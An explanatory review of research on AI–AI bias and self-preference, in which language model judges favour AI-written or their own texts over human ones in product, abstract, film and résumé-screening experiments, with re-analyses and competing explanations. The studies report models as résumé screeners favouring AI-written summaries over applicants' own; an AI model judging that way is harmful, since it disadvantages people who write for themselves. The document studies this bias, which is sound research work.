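# AI–AI Bias and Self-Preference in Language Models: The Evidence and Its Explanations

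## What the findings claim and what could explain them

People now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose between texts and grade them as well as to write them. When judging texts, many models favour one written by a language model over one written by a person on the same subject, and they do so more than human judges do. Researchers call this AI–AI bias. Some models also rate their own outputs above those of other models, which is called self-preference. Many decisions now involve models on both sides, as when an applicant drafts a letter with one model and the employer sifts the letters with another. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) gives hiring and content moderation as examples. These preferences appear in experiments, but their causes are much less certain.

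In one such experiment, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, took 109 products from an e-commerce site, each with its seller's description. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, reduce each description to a list of features. A model then wrote a new advertisement from the product's title and that list, without seeing the seller's wording. Finally, a model received both advertisements for the same product and had to recommend one. The prompt, given in the study's preprint, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), told the model that a client wanted a decision and that it must pick one even if the products were "more or less functionally identical".

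When GPT-4 had written the new advertisement, the models chose it 89% of the time, while human research assistants who did not know which text came from a machine chose it 36% of the time. The gap between these rates is the evidence for bias. The 89% rate alone could mean that GPT-4 writes better advertisements than the average seller, in which case the models would be right to prefer them. Laurito and colleagues therefore treat the human rate as a plausible upper limit on what quality could explain, and count only a preference above it as bias. This limit is rough because only six assistants judged the products. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

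### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on this subject often run together three claims, and the experiment with the advertisements bears directly on only one of them.

AI–AI bias is a language model's tendency to favour text written by language models over human text on the same subject, more than human judges do. The writer and the judge can be different models, so it counts if one of Meta's Llama models prefers GPT-4's advertisement to the human seller's. Showing this bias requires human text for comparison and human judges to set the baseline.

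Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of people or other models. It is a bias only where quality does not justify it, since a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right. Testing whether a model favours its *own* text in particular requires more than one judge. Suppose that model A picks its own advertisements over human ones 85% of the time, but picks model B's over human ones only 75% of the time. This looks like self-preference. But suppose that B, judging the same texts, picks A's 80% of the time and its own 70%. Both judges pick A's texts ten points more often than B's, so A's writing probably appeals to models in general. A also picks AI text five points more often than B does, whichever model wrote it. These two differences fully account for the results, so there is no own-model premium, meaning extra favour for a model's own text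 that remains after both are subtracted. If B had instead picked its own texts 80% of the time, A's ten-point lead would have appeared only with A as judge. There would then be some premium, but with only two models nobody could tell how much of it was A's and how much was B's.

Family preference is favour shown to the outputs of related models, such as those from the same developer or lineage. It is easy to mistake for the other claims. When GPT-4 picks an advertisement by its predecessor, GPT-3.5, over a human one, the choice looks like AI–AI bias. But part of the favour may be due to the models being related, and that part would shrink if the writer were a model from another developer. A judge that favours related models can also distort a comparison of developers, even if it never grades its own work.

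A preference for text generated by language models is easily misdescribed as a preference for a model's own text, as the titles of the two versions of the advertisement study show. The 2024 preprint has the subtitle "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content", although the Llama, Mixtral and Qwen models in it judged only text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The title of the published version refers to communications generated by large language models, which the design can support. Xu and colleagues likewise ask whether models favour content that *resembles* their outputs, but define self-preference bias as favour for content the model itself generated. Text can resemble a model's outputs when a related model, or a person with a similar style, wrote it.

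### Probability, perplexity and the model as judge

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, treats language models as predictors in this sense. To write, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. We can also use the model to score a text that someone else wrote, by recording the probability it gives to each token based on the tokens before it.

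Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token i given the earlier tokens) )

with the sum running over all the tokens. Take a text of four tokens to which a model gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.8. A second text, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, has logarithms that average −2.30, and its perplexity is 10. On average the model was as unsure of each token in the second text as if it had been guessing among ten equally likely ones, against fewer than three in the first. Because the formula averages over tokens, a long text does not score higher merely for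 being long.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same paragraph can have a perplexity of 8 for one model and 15 for another. It doesn't measure quality. A string of stock phrases has low perplexity, and a false sentence that many people have written may too, while a precise but unusual description has high perplexity. Text that a model generated tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it consists largely of tokens to which the model assigned high probability. It also tends to have low perplexity for other models trained on similar data.

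A model judge is a language model used to score or compare texts. The prompt contains the texts and a question, such as which of two answers is better or how many points out of ten an answer deserves, and the model writes a reply. Laurito and colleagues let the model answer freely, then sent the answer back in a second query that asked for the number of the chosen item in a fixed format a program could read. The verdict therefore comes from the same token probabilities as everything else the model writes. Anything in the prompt that makes "item 1" a more likely continuation than "item 2" shifts the verdict toward item 1, even if it has nothing to do with merit. The clearest example is position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list, and the usual remedy is to ask twice with the order reversed.

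### Favouring a group because one belongs to it

Talk of models siding with "their own kind" borrows an idea from social psychology. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, define social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the social categories they see themselves as belonging to. According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves, and this depends partly on how they view their groups, which they judge by comparison with other groups. So they try to see their own group as better than some relevant other group, and try to make it so. In-group identification, in this sense, means treating oneself as a member of a group and favouring its members because they are members.

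The theory also requires that people see the group membership as part of their own self-concept. Tajfel and Turner state that it is not enough for others to define them as a group. Two models therefore do not become an in-group for each other just because engineers and users classify both as "AI".

The experiments behind the theory began with the question of how little it takes to make people discriminate. Henri Tajfel reported early results in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970). The experimenters sorted people into groups on trivial or arbitrary grounds. Banyard and Grayson, in *Experiments in intergroup discrimination (Tajfel 1970)*, describe boys whose groups were supposedly based on their taste in paintings, including Paul Klee's, but were actually assigned at random. Hornsey (2008), in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*, describes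 one version in which people were told they had over- or underestimated the number of dots on a page, and another in which they were openly assigned to groups by coin toss.

Each participant then worked alone through a booklet, dividing points or money between pairs of other participants. The booklet identified the recipients only by a code number and a group, for example member 51 of group X and member 33 of group Y. Nobody could award anything to himself. The participants had not met as groups, and there was no earlier conflict between the groups.

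Fair division was common, but people still gave more to members of their own group, a result Tajfel and Turner describe as highly reliable. They also report that participants cared more about the difference between the groups than about their own group's total. In a hypothetical case, such a participant would choose to give a fellow member 7 points and an outsider 1 rather than 12 and 11, even though the fellow member gets less.

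This design separates group membership from merit because the allocator has no work to assess and no reputation to consult. The allocator also gains nothing either way. Assigning the groups by coin toss rules out similarity as well. If the groups had reflected real differences in taste or skill, people might have favoured those who resembled them, regardless of group. When Michael Billig and Tajfel made the assignment openly random, the favouritism persisted, and membership alone produced more discrimination than similarity alone. Whether similarity or membership explains the favouritism is also a question for language models, where the judge's prose nearly always resembles the text it is judging and membership is a conjecture.

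Critics of the experiments objected that participants discriminated because they inferred from the mention of groups what the experimenter expected. Tajfel and Turner replied that one cannot test the effect of categories without mentioning them, and that in interviews afterwards only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis. Tajfel added that the objection leaves the main question unanswered, which is why a mere hint produces competition between groups so much more readily than fairness. The objection is stronger for language models, because a prompt that introduces two groups and an allocation task resembles published accounts of these experiments, and a model trained on such accounts could continue the pattern.

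### Four explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation is that the AI text is better, perhaps because it is clearer or more complete, and the judge responds to that. Models preferred the AI-written advertisements more than people did, which suggests, though not decisively, that quality is not the full explanation. In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues allow that models might be "superhuman" shoppers that pick up signals of quality people miss. They also point out that the model's task was to choose a product. A better advertisement does not make the product itself better. The abstract of a scientific paper is different because its style shows how the authors write, and a reader can reasonably infer something from that.

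According to the familiarity explanation, models favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A judge would therefore rate text that has low perplexity for it higher than the text merits. This would account for all three claims, since the judge would favour its own text most, then text from related models, then text from unrelated models, and human prose least. A person who wrote very predictably would also benefit.

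The third candidate explanation is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own outputs from those of others. For this to explain self-preference, the model must detect that a text is its own, perhaps without saying so, and that detection must raise the score it gives. A model could recognise its own text without scoring it higher. Even if both conditions hold, self-recognition explains only why a model favours its own text, not why it favours text from other models.

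The last explanation is that the judge identifies with AI systems as a group. It would treat "AI" as a category that includes itself and favour whatever belongs to that category. The bias would then not depend on which model wrote the text, and it could appear even when there is no text to judge.

Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by holding one factor fixed and changing another. They can match the texts for quality, equalise their perplexity for the judge, or have a different model write them. They can change only the authorship label, a true or false statement of who wrote the text. They can also remove the text and have the model divide points between an AI system and a person. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the preference if it were the only cause.

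| Explanation | Quality matched | Perplexity equalised | Author is another model | Only the label changes | No text to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better text | Disappears | Remains if one text is still better | The better text wins, whoever wrote it | No change | No preference |
| Familiarity | Remains | Disappears | Remains so far as the judge finds the text predictable | Little or no change | No preference |
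| Self-recognition | Remains for the judge's own text | Remains if the judge still recognises its text | Disappears, unless the judge takes the text for its own | Moves if the label names the judge itself | No preference, unless the counterpart is a copy of the judge |
| Identification with AI systems | Remains | Remains if the text still passes for AI-written | Remains | Moves with "AI" or "human" | Remains: the AI counterpart gets more |

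Real experiments are hard to fit neatly into these cells. Experimenters have to match texts for quality, and if they rely on human raters, the raters' tastes become the standard. Perplexity is also hard to control for, because it may be the cue by which a model recognises its own writing. Rewriting texts to equalise perplexity could then remove recognition along with familiarity, and if the preference disappeared, the experimenter would not know which of the two had caused it.

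Changing only the label is cleaner, since the text stays the same, but "AI" and "human" carry expectations, unlike groups assigned by a coin toss. A judge told that a machine wrote an answer may expect fewer spelling mistakes, or more invented facts, and mark it accordingly without identifying with either group. Likewise, in tests without a text, a model might give an AI partner more because it expects the partner to be competent. To show identification, an experiment has to make those expectations irrelevant, as Tajfel's booklets did.

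These four explanations are not the only possible ones. Laurito and colleagues suggest that human prose sometimes carries signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, which AI prose mostly lacks. They suggest that a model with ordinary social prejudices would therefore rate the human text lower. This would look like AI–AI bias even if the model did not favor AI text for being AI-written.

Several of these causes can act together, and their effects may not simply add. In the advertisement study, GPT-4's text may have been better in some respects and also more predictable to the judges, and that predictability may have revealed that a machine wrote it. Evidence for one explanation is therefore seldom evidence against another. If a test removes half of the preference by controlling for one cause, other causes may still explain the rest.

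Even a result that fits the bottom row of the table throughout would establish only a pattern of behaviour. Tajfel and Turner count some emotional involvement in the shared category as part of what makes a group, and a rate of choices does not measure that. A model can show the same pattern without feeling any loyalty, by reproducing patterns in human writing. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 language models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant, praised the in-group and disparaged the out-group much as people do. The "we" in such a sentence refers to whatever speaker the text implies, and the model continues the sentence as people tend to. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave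 AI agents a minimal-group task and likewise traced the favouritism they found to regularities in human social data.

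## Models choosing between human-written and AI-written descriptions

The test with 109 product advertisements was one of three that Laurito and colleagues ran with the same design. They adapted the design from a study of hiring discrimination by Carlsson and Rooth (2007), who sent Swedish employers identical job applications under either a Swedish-sounding or an Arab-sounding name. Since only the name differed, it alone could explain any difference in how the employers responded.

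Laurito and colleagues tested whether language models discriminate against people in a comparable way, but their prompts never mention who wrote a text, so style signals authorship instead of a name. The test is therefore closer to ordinary use, where authorship is rarely stated, but the result is harder to interpret because two texts differ in many respects at once. A model that picks the AI text might be responding to clearer sentences or a better choice of details, so the researchers also asked people to choose between the same texts.

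### Products, papers and films

The second test used 100 scientific papers. A model read each paper without its abstract and wrote a new abstract. The prompt asked for roughly as many words as the original, because without a limit the models' abstracts were two or three times as long. A judge then saw both abstracts and chose which paper belonged in a literature review.

The third test used 250 films. The human text was the plot summary from Wikipedia, and the writing model wrote its summary from only the film's title and year. The judge had to recommend one film for purchase. All the films predate 2013, so the writing model could have learned about them in training, but the two summaries of a film may still differ in their facts as well as their style. The human and AI advertisements match more closely because the writing model worked from the features in the seller's text.

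Five models both wrote and judged texts: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Each judged texts from all five models, including its own. Laurito and colleagues gave each model every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and dropped any answer that did not name a clear choice.

Thirteen research assistants, recruited through an online job board, provided the human comparison. Six judged each kind of text, and they could say they had no preference. The AI-written texts they judged came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so human and model preferences can be compared only for text from those two models.

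| Text | Writer | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The product advertisements provide the strongest evidence of AI–AI bias. People mostly chose the seller's advertisement while models mostly chose GPT-4's, so whatever attracted the models to GPT-4's text did not attract people.

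People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, though less strongly than the models did. GPT-4 may write better abstracts than many scientists, and writing style is a fairer basis for judging a paper than a product. In their preprint, which covered products and papers but not films, Laurito and colleagues called the evidence of discrimination clear for products and inconclusive for papers. The film results are even weaker evidence, since the gap disappears when GPT-3.5 writes the descriptions.

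The human rates are also less firm than the models' rates. For GPT-4's advertisements, the preprint gives 28% and the published article 36%. The rates also depend on whether undecided answers are counted. In the preprint, the assistants comparing GPT-3.5's abstracts with the originals chose the AI text 114 times and the human text 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. Laurito and colleagues report this as 46% for the AI text, with undecided answers included in the total. They left out the models' undecided answers, and doing the same for people raises the human rate to 53%. For GPT-4's advertisements, it raises the rate by only about two points. If they calculated the published percentages in the same way, correcting them would narrow the gap between models and people by several points for abstracts and barely change it for products.

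The preprint also shows that the judges were not just responding to sales language when they preferred AI-written product descriptions. Laurito and colleagues first prompted the writing model to make the advertisement attractive to buyers, and the results tended to exaggerate. They then tried a second prompt that asked for a plain product listing, with no mention of attracting buyers. GPT-4 as judge chose GPT-4's text 88% of the time with the first prompt and 87% with the second. Llama 3 70B had the largest drop among the eight judges, from 89% to 79%. The smallest judge, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, had hardly any preference under either prompt, at 53% and 56%.

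A letter in the same journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), responded to the published article. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) address the letter's conceptual questions about identity, but first correct what they see as a possible misunderstanding about the human texts. These were real product descriptions from e-commerce sites, scientific abstracts and Wikipedia summaries. They say that experts typically write the product descriptions and abstracts, since sellers often hire professionals and scientists put a lot of effort into their abstracts.

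This matters because a preference for AI text would mean little if careless amateurs had written the human texts. But the argument is based on how people usually produce such texts, not on a check of who wrote these 109 descriptions. The assistants preferred the sellers' advertisements to GPT-4's, which is better evidence that the sellers' advertisements were respectable.

### How position bias hides a preference

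Showing each pair in both orders balances position bias but does not remove it. A tendency to pick the first text favors the AI text in one order and the human text in the other, which pulls the measured rate of choosing the AI text toward 50%.

Laurito and colleagues illustrate this in the preprint. Suppose a judge picks the first text regardless of content in 80 out of 100 choices, and picks the AI text 90% of the time in the other 20. The AI text comes first in half of the 80, so it is chosen 40 times there and 18 times in the other 20. The measured rate is 58%, even though the judge picked the AI text 90% of the time when content affected its choice.

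In general, if position settles a share q of the choices and the judge picks the AI text at a rate c in the rest, then

measured rate = q/2 + (1 − q) × c

Some of the judges in the published study strongly favored whichever text came first. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 73% of the time when comparing sellers' advertisements with GPT-4's. GPT-4 did the same with film summaries, but chose the first advertisement only 57% of the time. Laurito and colleagues suggest that some models' real preference for AI-written text may be stronger than their figures show.

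That follows only if the habit of choosing by position overrode a preference. A judge may instead fall back on position when it sees little difference between two texts. In that case, 58% is a better measure than 90% of the judge's leaning across all the pairs.

### Whether judges favoured their own model's text

Because the same five models wrote and judged, each test's results form a grid of 25 cells, one for each pairing of writer and judge. The grid can help show whether models favor their own text more than other models' text, which two models alone could not settle. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the three grids from the counts in the study's public repository, which cover 21,828 valid choices, and every cell matched the published value.

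Each cell holds the share of choices in which judge j preferred writer i's text to the human one. Żatuchin split that share into parts:

share(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ × [i = j] + e(i, j)

Here μ is the overall average, a(i) is how much writer i's text appeals to all the judges, and b(j) is how strongly judge j favors AI text in general. The bracketed term equals 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference a judge shows for its own text. e(i, j) is the variation the other terms leave unexplained.

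The premium, γ, is the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other twenty. Each model appears once as a writer and once as a judge in the own-model cells, so a popular writer or a lenient judge raises both averages equally, and the subtraction cancels both effects.

Żatuchin used a permutation test to check whether a premium could be due to chance. If it makes no difference whether a judge and a writer are the same model, premiums should be similar whichever of the five judges is labeled each writer's "own". There are 120 ways to assign these labels, and the p-value is the share of them that give a premium at least as large as the observed one. In the table, power is the chance that the test would have detected a true premium of 0.05, or five percentage points.

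| Texts | Average of own-model cells | Average of other cells | Premium | p | Power at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 | 82% |
| Abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 | 88% |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 | 42% |
| All three | | | +0.019 | 0.14 | 97% |

For the three tests together, the 95% interval for a model's extra preference for its own text runs from −0.008 to 0.046. A premium of five points or more is unlikely, but the data can't rule out one of two or three points. Even at the top of the interval, the premium would be small compared with the general preference for AI text. All five judges chose GPT-4's advertisements between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Across the three tests, the model that wrote the text chose it more often than any other judge did in only four of the 15 combinations of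 writer and kind of text, compared with three expected by chance.

Żatuchin also reports an analysis with the opposite result. When individual choices are treated as the units, allowing for repeated use of the same items, the pooled premium appears highly significant, and almost all of it comes from the films. Żatuchin rejects this interpretation because whole cells vary far more than random variation in single choices would produce, by a factor of about four overall and seven for the films. Repeated runs in the repository illustrate the problem. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, it chose the AI text 54% of the time in one run, 66% in another and 70% in the published one, while the number of unusable answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142. Something unrelated to authorship was shifting the entire cell, so an analysis of single choices will count some of these shifts as a premium.

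This is a good reason to distrust the significant result, but it doesn't show that the film premium is zero. The film estimate is the largest of the three, and the test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true premium of that size.

Position bias could also have hidden a premium. The repository records which position the judge chose for 27 runs, and Żatuchin found that in the median run, position determined the judge's choice on 40% of the items. The most striking case is the advertisements by Llama 3.1 70B, where position determined the choice on 72% of the items when Llama judged but only 26% when other models did. As a result, Llama appeared to favor its own advertisements almost 20 points less than the other judges did. But among the items where the judge chose the same text in both orders, Llama chose its own advertisements about two points more often than the other judges chose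 them. Żatuchin could make this comparison for only four combinations of writer and text, and on average, limiting the analysis to these items did not change the premium.

The grids provide little evidence about family preference, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the only two models from the same developer. They chose each other's texts slightly less often than expected from the rest of the grid. A larger study would need several models from each developer to test for this. Adding models would also help to detect a small premium, and would do so more efficiently than adding trials. By Żatuchin's estimate, eight models with 200 choices per cell would give about the same power as five models with 3,000 per cell.

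The re-analysis has the same limits as the original study, which used one prompt for each task and one AI text for each item. Its only author, Żatuchin, also has a commercial interest in the answer as the head of Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands. A seller can write one text for all engines if models prefer the same texts, but a text tuned for one engine may do badly with another if each model prefers its own prose. Żatuchin declares this interest, and anyone can check the figures against the public counts.

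Żatuchin found a much larger own-model premium, 0.148, in one other grid, from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan and colleagues, 2024). Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The p-value was 1/24, the lowest possible in a grid of four models. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question usually states what the model already believes, so the model may favour it because it agrees with the content. The models also favoured passages by related models almost as much as their own, which fits a preference for their model family at least as well as a preference for their own text.

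Generative search engines, which use a language model to write answers from web pages, also seem to share preferences. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, inferred rules describing which web content each engine prefers. Żatuchin reports that 79% to 84% of the rules were common to engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude, and that rules specific to one engine added only 1% to 8%. The rules concern web content in general, so they do not show that the engines prefer AI text to human text, but they make it less surprising that five models from four developers preferred the same advertisements.

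### Choosing between résumés

Hiring is the most obvious place where a shared preference for AI text could harm people, and Xu and colleagues tested for that preference in hiring with a much larger set of texts. They started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had posted on a résumé-building site before language models came into wide use. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé, where applicants describe themselves in free prose, and had a model write a new summary of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé.

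The model then acted as a résumé screener. It saw the human-written summary and its own, in random order and without the rest of the résumé, and had to pick the stronger candidate. The study tested nine models, all released in 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the percentage of times a model chooses its own summary minus the percentage of times it chooses the human one. GPT-4o scored 97.6, so it chose its own summary almost 99 times out of 100. The other large models scored between 93 and 96. Mistral 7B scored 57 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 26, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored −3, which shows no preference for its own text. The article describes models with such scores as up to "98% more likely" to pick their own summaries. This understates the effect, because GPT-4o picked its own about 80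 times as often as the human one.

These are raw preferences, and the models' summaries may have been better. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated how much authorship still mattered after controlling for measurable features of the two texts, including length, use of long words, emotional tone, pronouns and two measures of how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, the odds that GPT-4o would prefer its own summary were ten to one, or 91% against 9%, which gives a score of 82. The other adjusted scores ranged from 67 to 79 for the larger models, and were 28 for Mistral 7B and 12 for Llama 3.2 3B.

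This adjustment is at best a weak control for quality. Counts of pronouns and long words measure some aspects of style, but a summary can match another on all of them and still be vaguer or less convincing. The adjustment could also remove part of the bias itself, if models favour AI text because of features that the analysis adjusts for, such as tone.

The first design has a more basic problem. The judge saw only the summaries, and two summaries of the same résumé can contain different information. In a sample from the appendix to Xu and colleagues' article, the applicant wrote a summary asking for a job in customer service and praising their own friendly attitude. GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé mentions a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and experience as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. Anyone choosing the stronger candidate from those two texts would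 have good reason to pick the second.

Another experiment addresses this objection more directly. Xu and colleagues had each model revise the applicant's own summary, with instructions to improve the wording without adding, removing or exaggerating anything. In one sample, GPT-4o changed little beyond turning fragments into fuller sentences. Some of the smaller models did not follow the instructions. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, credited an applicant with "driving business growth", which the original summary did not mention.

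| Judge | New summary, raw | New summary, adjusted | Revised summary, raw | Revised summary, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 82 | 79 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 79 | 93 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96 | 78 | 79 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 72 | 91 | 64 |

The preference fell but remained large. GPT-4o still chose its revision over the original nine times out of ten before adjustment. Differences in the facts mentioned can't explain much of that, at least where the model followed its instructions. The revision was meant to improve the wording, so better wording could explain the preference.

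### Blind readers as a measure of quality

Testing whether a model's preference goes beyond better wording requires people to judge the same texts without knowing who wrote them. Xu and colleagues recruited 18 such readers online and gave each 30 pairs. Three readers worked on each comparison, such as GPT-4o's new summaries against human ones. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the readers had judged the human summary better.

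This result is weaker evidence against the quality explanation than it looks, because the readers and the models did different tasks. The readers' instructions, which Xu and colleagues reprint, linked to the full résumé and asked which summary represented it more effectively. The models were not given the résumé and had to say which candidate was stronger. A reader could therefore mark down a summary for overselling the applicant, but a model that saw only the summary could not tell. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference rather than from a preference for AI prose.

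The advertisement study comes closer to a fair comparison, because the assistants and the models chose between products using the same two descriptions. But the assistants were few and were not real buyers, and the rate at which they chose the AI-written descriptions is a debatable upper limit on how much of the models' preference quality could explain. People may miss merits that a model detects, but they may also dislike the style of AI advertising for reasons unrelated to how informative it is, which would widen the gap just as the models' liking for it does. The 53-point gap shows that the assistants and the models have different preferences, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is error on the models' side.

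The quality explanation does not fit the overall pattern well, however. If models were simply picking the better text, and people could recognise better text reasonably well, the models' preference for AI-written text should be strongest where people share it. In Laurito and colleagues' results, it is strongest for advertisements, the only kind of text where people preferred the human version. Quality could explain this only if people are poor judges of advertisements in particular. It remains a plausible explanation for much of the effect in abstracts and résumé summaries.

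### Own summaries against other models' summaries

Xu and colleagues call the preference for AI summaries over human ones self-preference, but their main test can't distinguish self-preference from AI–AI bias. Each judge compared the human summary only with its own, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o would have preferred DeepSeek's summaries to the human ones just as strongly.

In a second test, three of the models chose between their own summaries and those of the other two. The table shows whose summaries each model favoured, and by how many points, after adjustment for the measured features.

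| Writers compared | Judge | New summaries | Revised summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek by 12 | DeepSeek by 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | GPT-4o | DeepSeek by 18 | DeepSeek by 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek by 16 | DeepSeek by 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama by 2 (not significant) | Llama by 6 |
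| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o by 5 (not significant) | Llama by 25 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o by 3 (not significant) | Llama by 33 |

DeepSeek chose its own summaries in every comparison, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, by a similar margin. When the models revised existing summaries, both GPT-4o and Llama preferred Llama's version to GPT-4o's. In these cases the judges agreed on which model wrote better summaries, so a model's choice of its own summaries need not reflect self-preference. DeepSeek against Llama was the only comparison in which both models preferred their own summaries, and the margins were modest.

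Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that models consistently prefer their own résumés to those of other models. Their results don't support "consistently", and in the body of the article they describe the preference as heterogeneous and specific to each model. DeepSeek favoured its own new summaries over Llama's by 69 points before adjustment for measured features and by 16 after it, so differences in those features seem to account for most of that preference. When Xu and colleagues used the blind readers' verdicts as the standard of quality, they found no significant self-preference between models. But with so few readers, the estimates are very imprecise. Llama's preference for its own text over GPT-4o's, for example, was 13 points, with an interval from −22 to 47.

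The résumé study therefore agrees better with Żatuchin's finding than its title suggests. In both, models show a large preference for AI text over human text and little sign of a general preference for their own text.

### The simulated shortlist and two remedies

To estimate what this would mean for applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated the first round of hiring. They drew five candidates from one occupation and entered each twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the model doing the screening. The model had to shortlist four of the ten entries. An unbiased screener would pick two of each kind on average. Over 30 runs in each of the 24 occupations, the model shortlisted its own summaries more often in every occupation, with an advantage of 23% to 60%. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in fields like agriculture and the automobile trade.

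The article presents this as the benefit of using the same model as the employer. Yet the simulation included no applicants who used a different model, so the benefit may come from using any capable model. If the models have to match, applicants would benefit from finding out which one the employer uses. If any capable model works, the disadvantage falls on people who write their own summaries, whichever model the employer has chosen. The mixed results between models favour this second explanation. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, which the simulation deliberately held constant within each pair, and a real screener would have the whole résumé.

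Xu and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was an instruction telling the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé, and to consider only the quality of the content. It lowered the adjusted preference most for Llama 3.3 70B, from 79 to 30, compared with 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. They chose this remedy because they believed that models recognise their own writing and prefer it for that reason. The instruction does not test that belief, because it also directs the judge toward the content, which could reduce the preference whether or not the judge recognises its own writing.

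The second remedy had the original judge vote alongside the two smallest Llama models, whose own preferences were weak. The vote reduced the preference further, to 30 for GPT-4o, 29 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Part of that reduction would occur even if the two small models chose at random. Half the time they would disagree with each other, and the large model would cast the deciding vote. The other half they would agree, and their shared choice would win, whatever the large model preferred. The panel's preference would then be exactly half that of the large model. The actual reductions were larger, between 60% and 71%, so the small models may have contributed more than noise. But an employer who adopts such a panel should check that it still picks the better candidate, because random votes would weaken sound judgements as much as biased ones.

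## Model judges scoring their own answers against others'

Researchers and developers also use model judges to compare models with each other. These comparisons can test for self-preference because the judge's own answers are often among those it scores. Most include no human text, so they can't reveal a general preference for AI writing.

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two widely used ways of comparing chatbots. In the same study, they reported that model judges agreed well with people but had several biases, including a tendency to favour their own answers, which the researchers called self-enhancement bias.

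How often a judge picks its own answers is poor evidence of bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model, ranked its own above only 18.8%. The other judges also put Opus's answers at or near the top, so its high rate may not reflect bias. They ranked Qwen's answers even lower than Qwen did, so Qwen may favour its own answers despite its low rate.

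To show bias, researchers therefore need some estimate of how often the judge should have chosen itself.

### Tasks with checkable answers

One solution is to use questions with known answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, and programming tasks checked by running the code. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if it picked a different winner each time.

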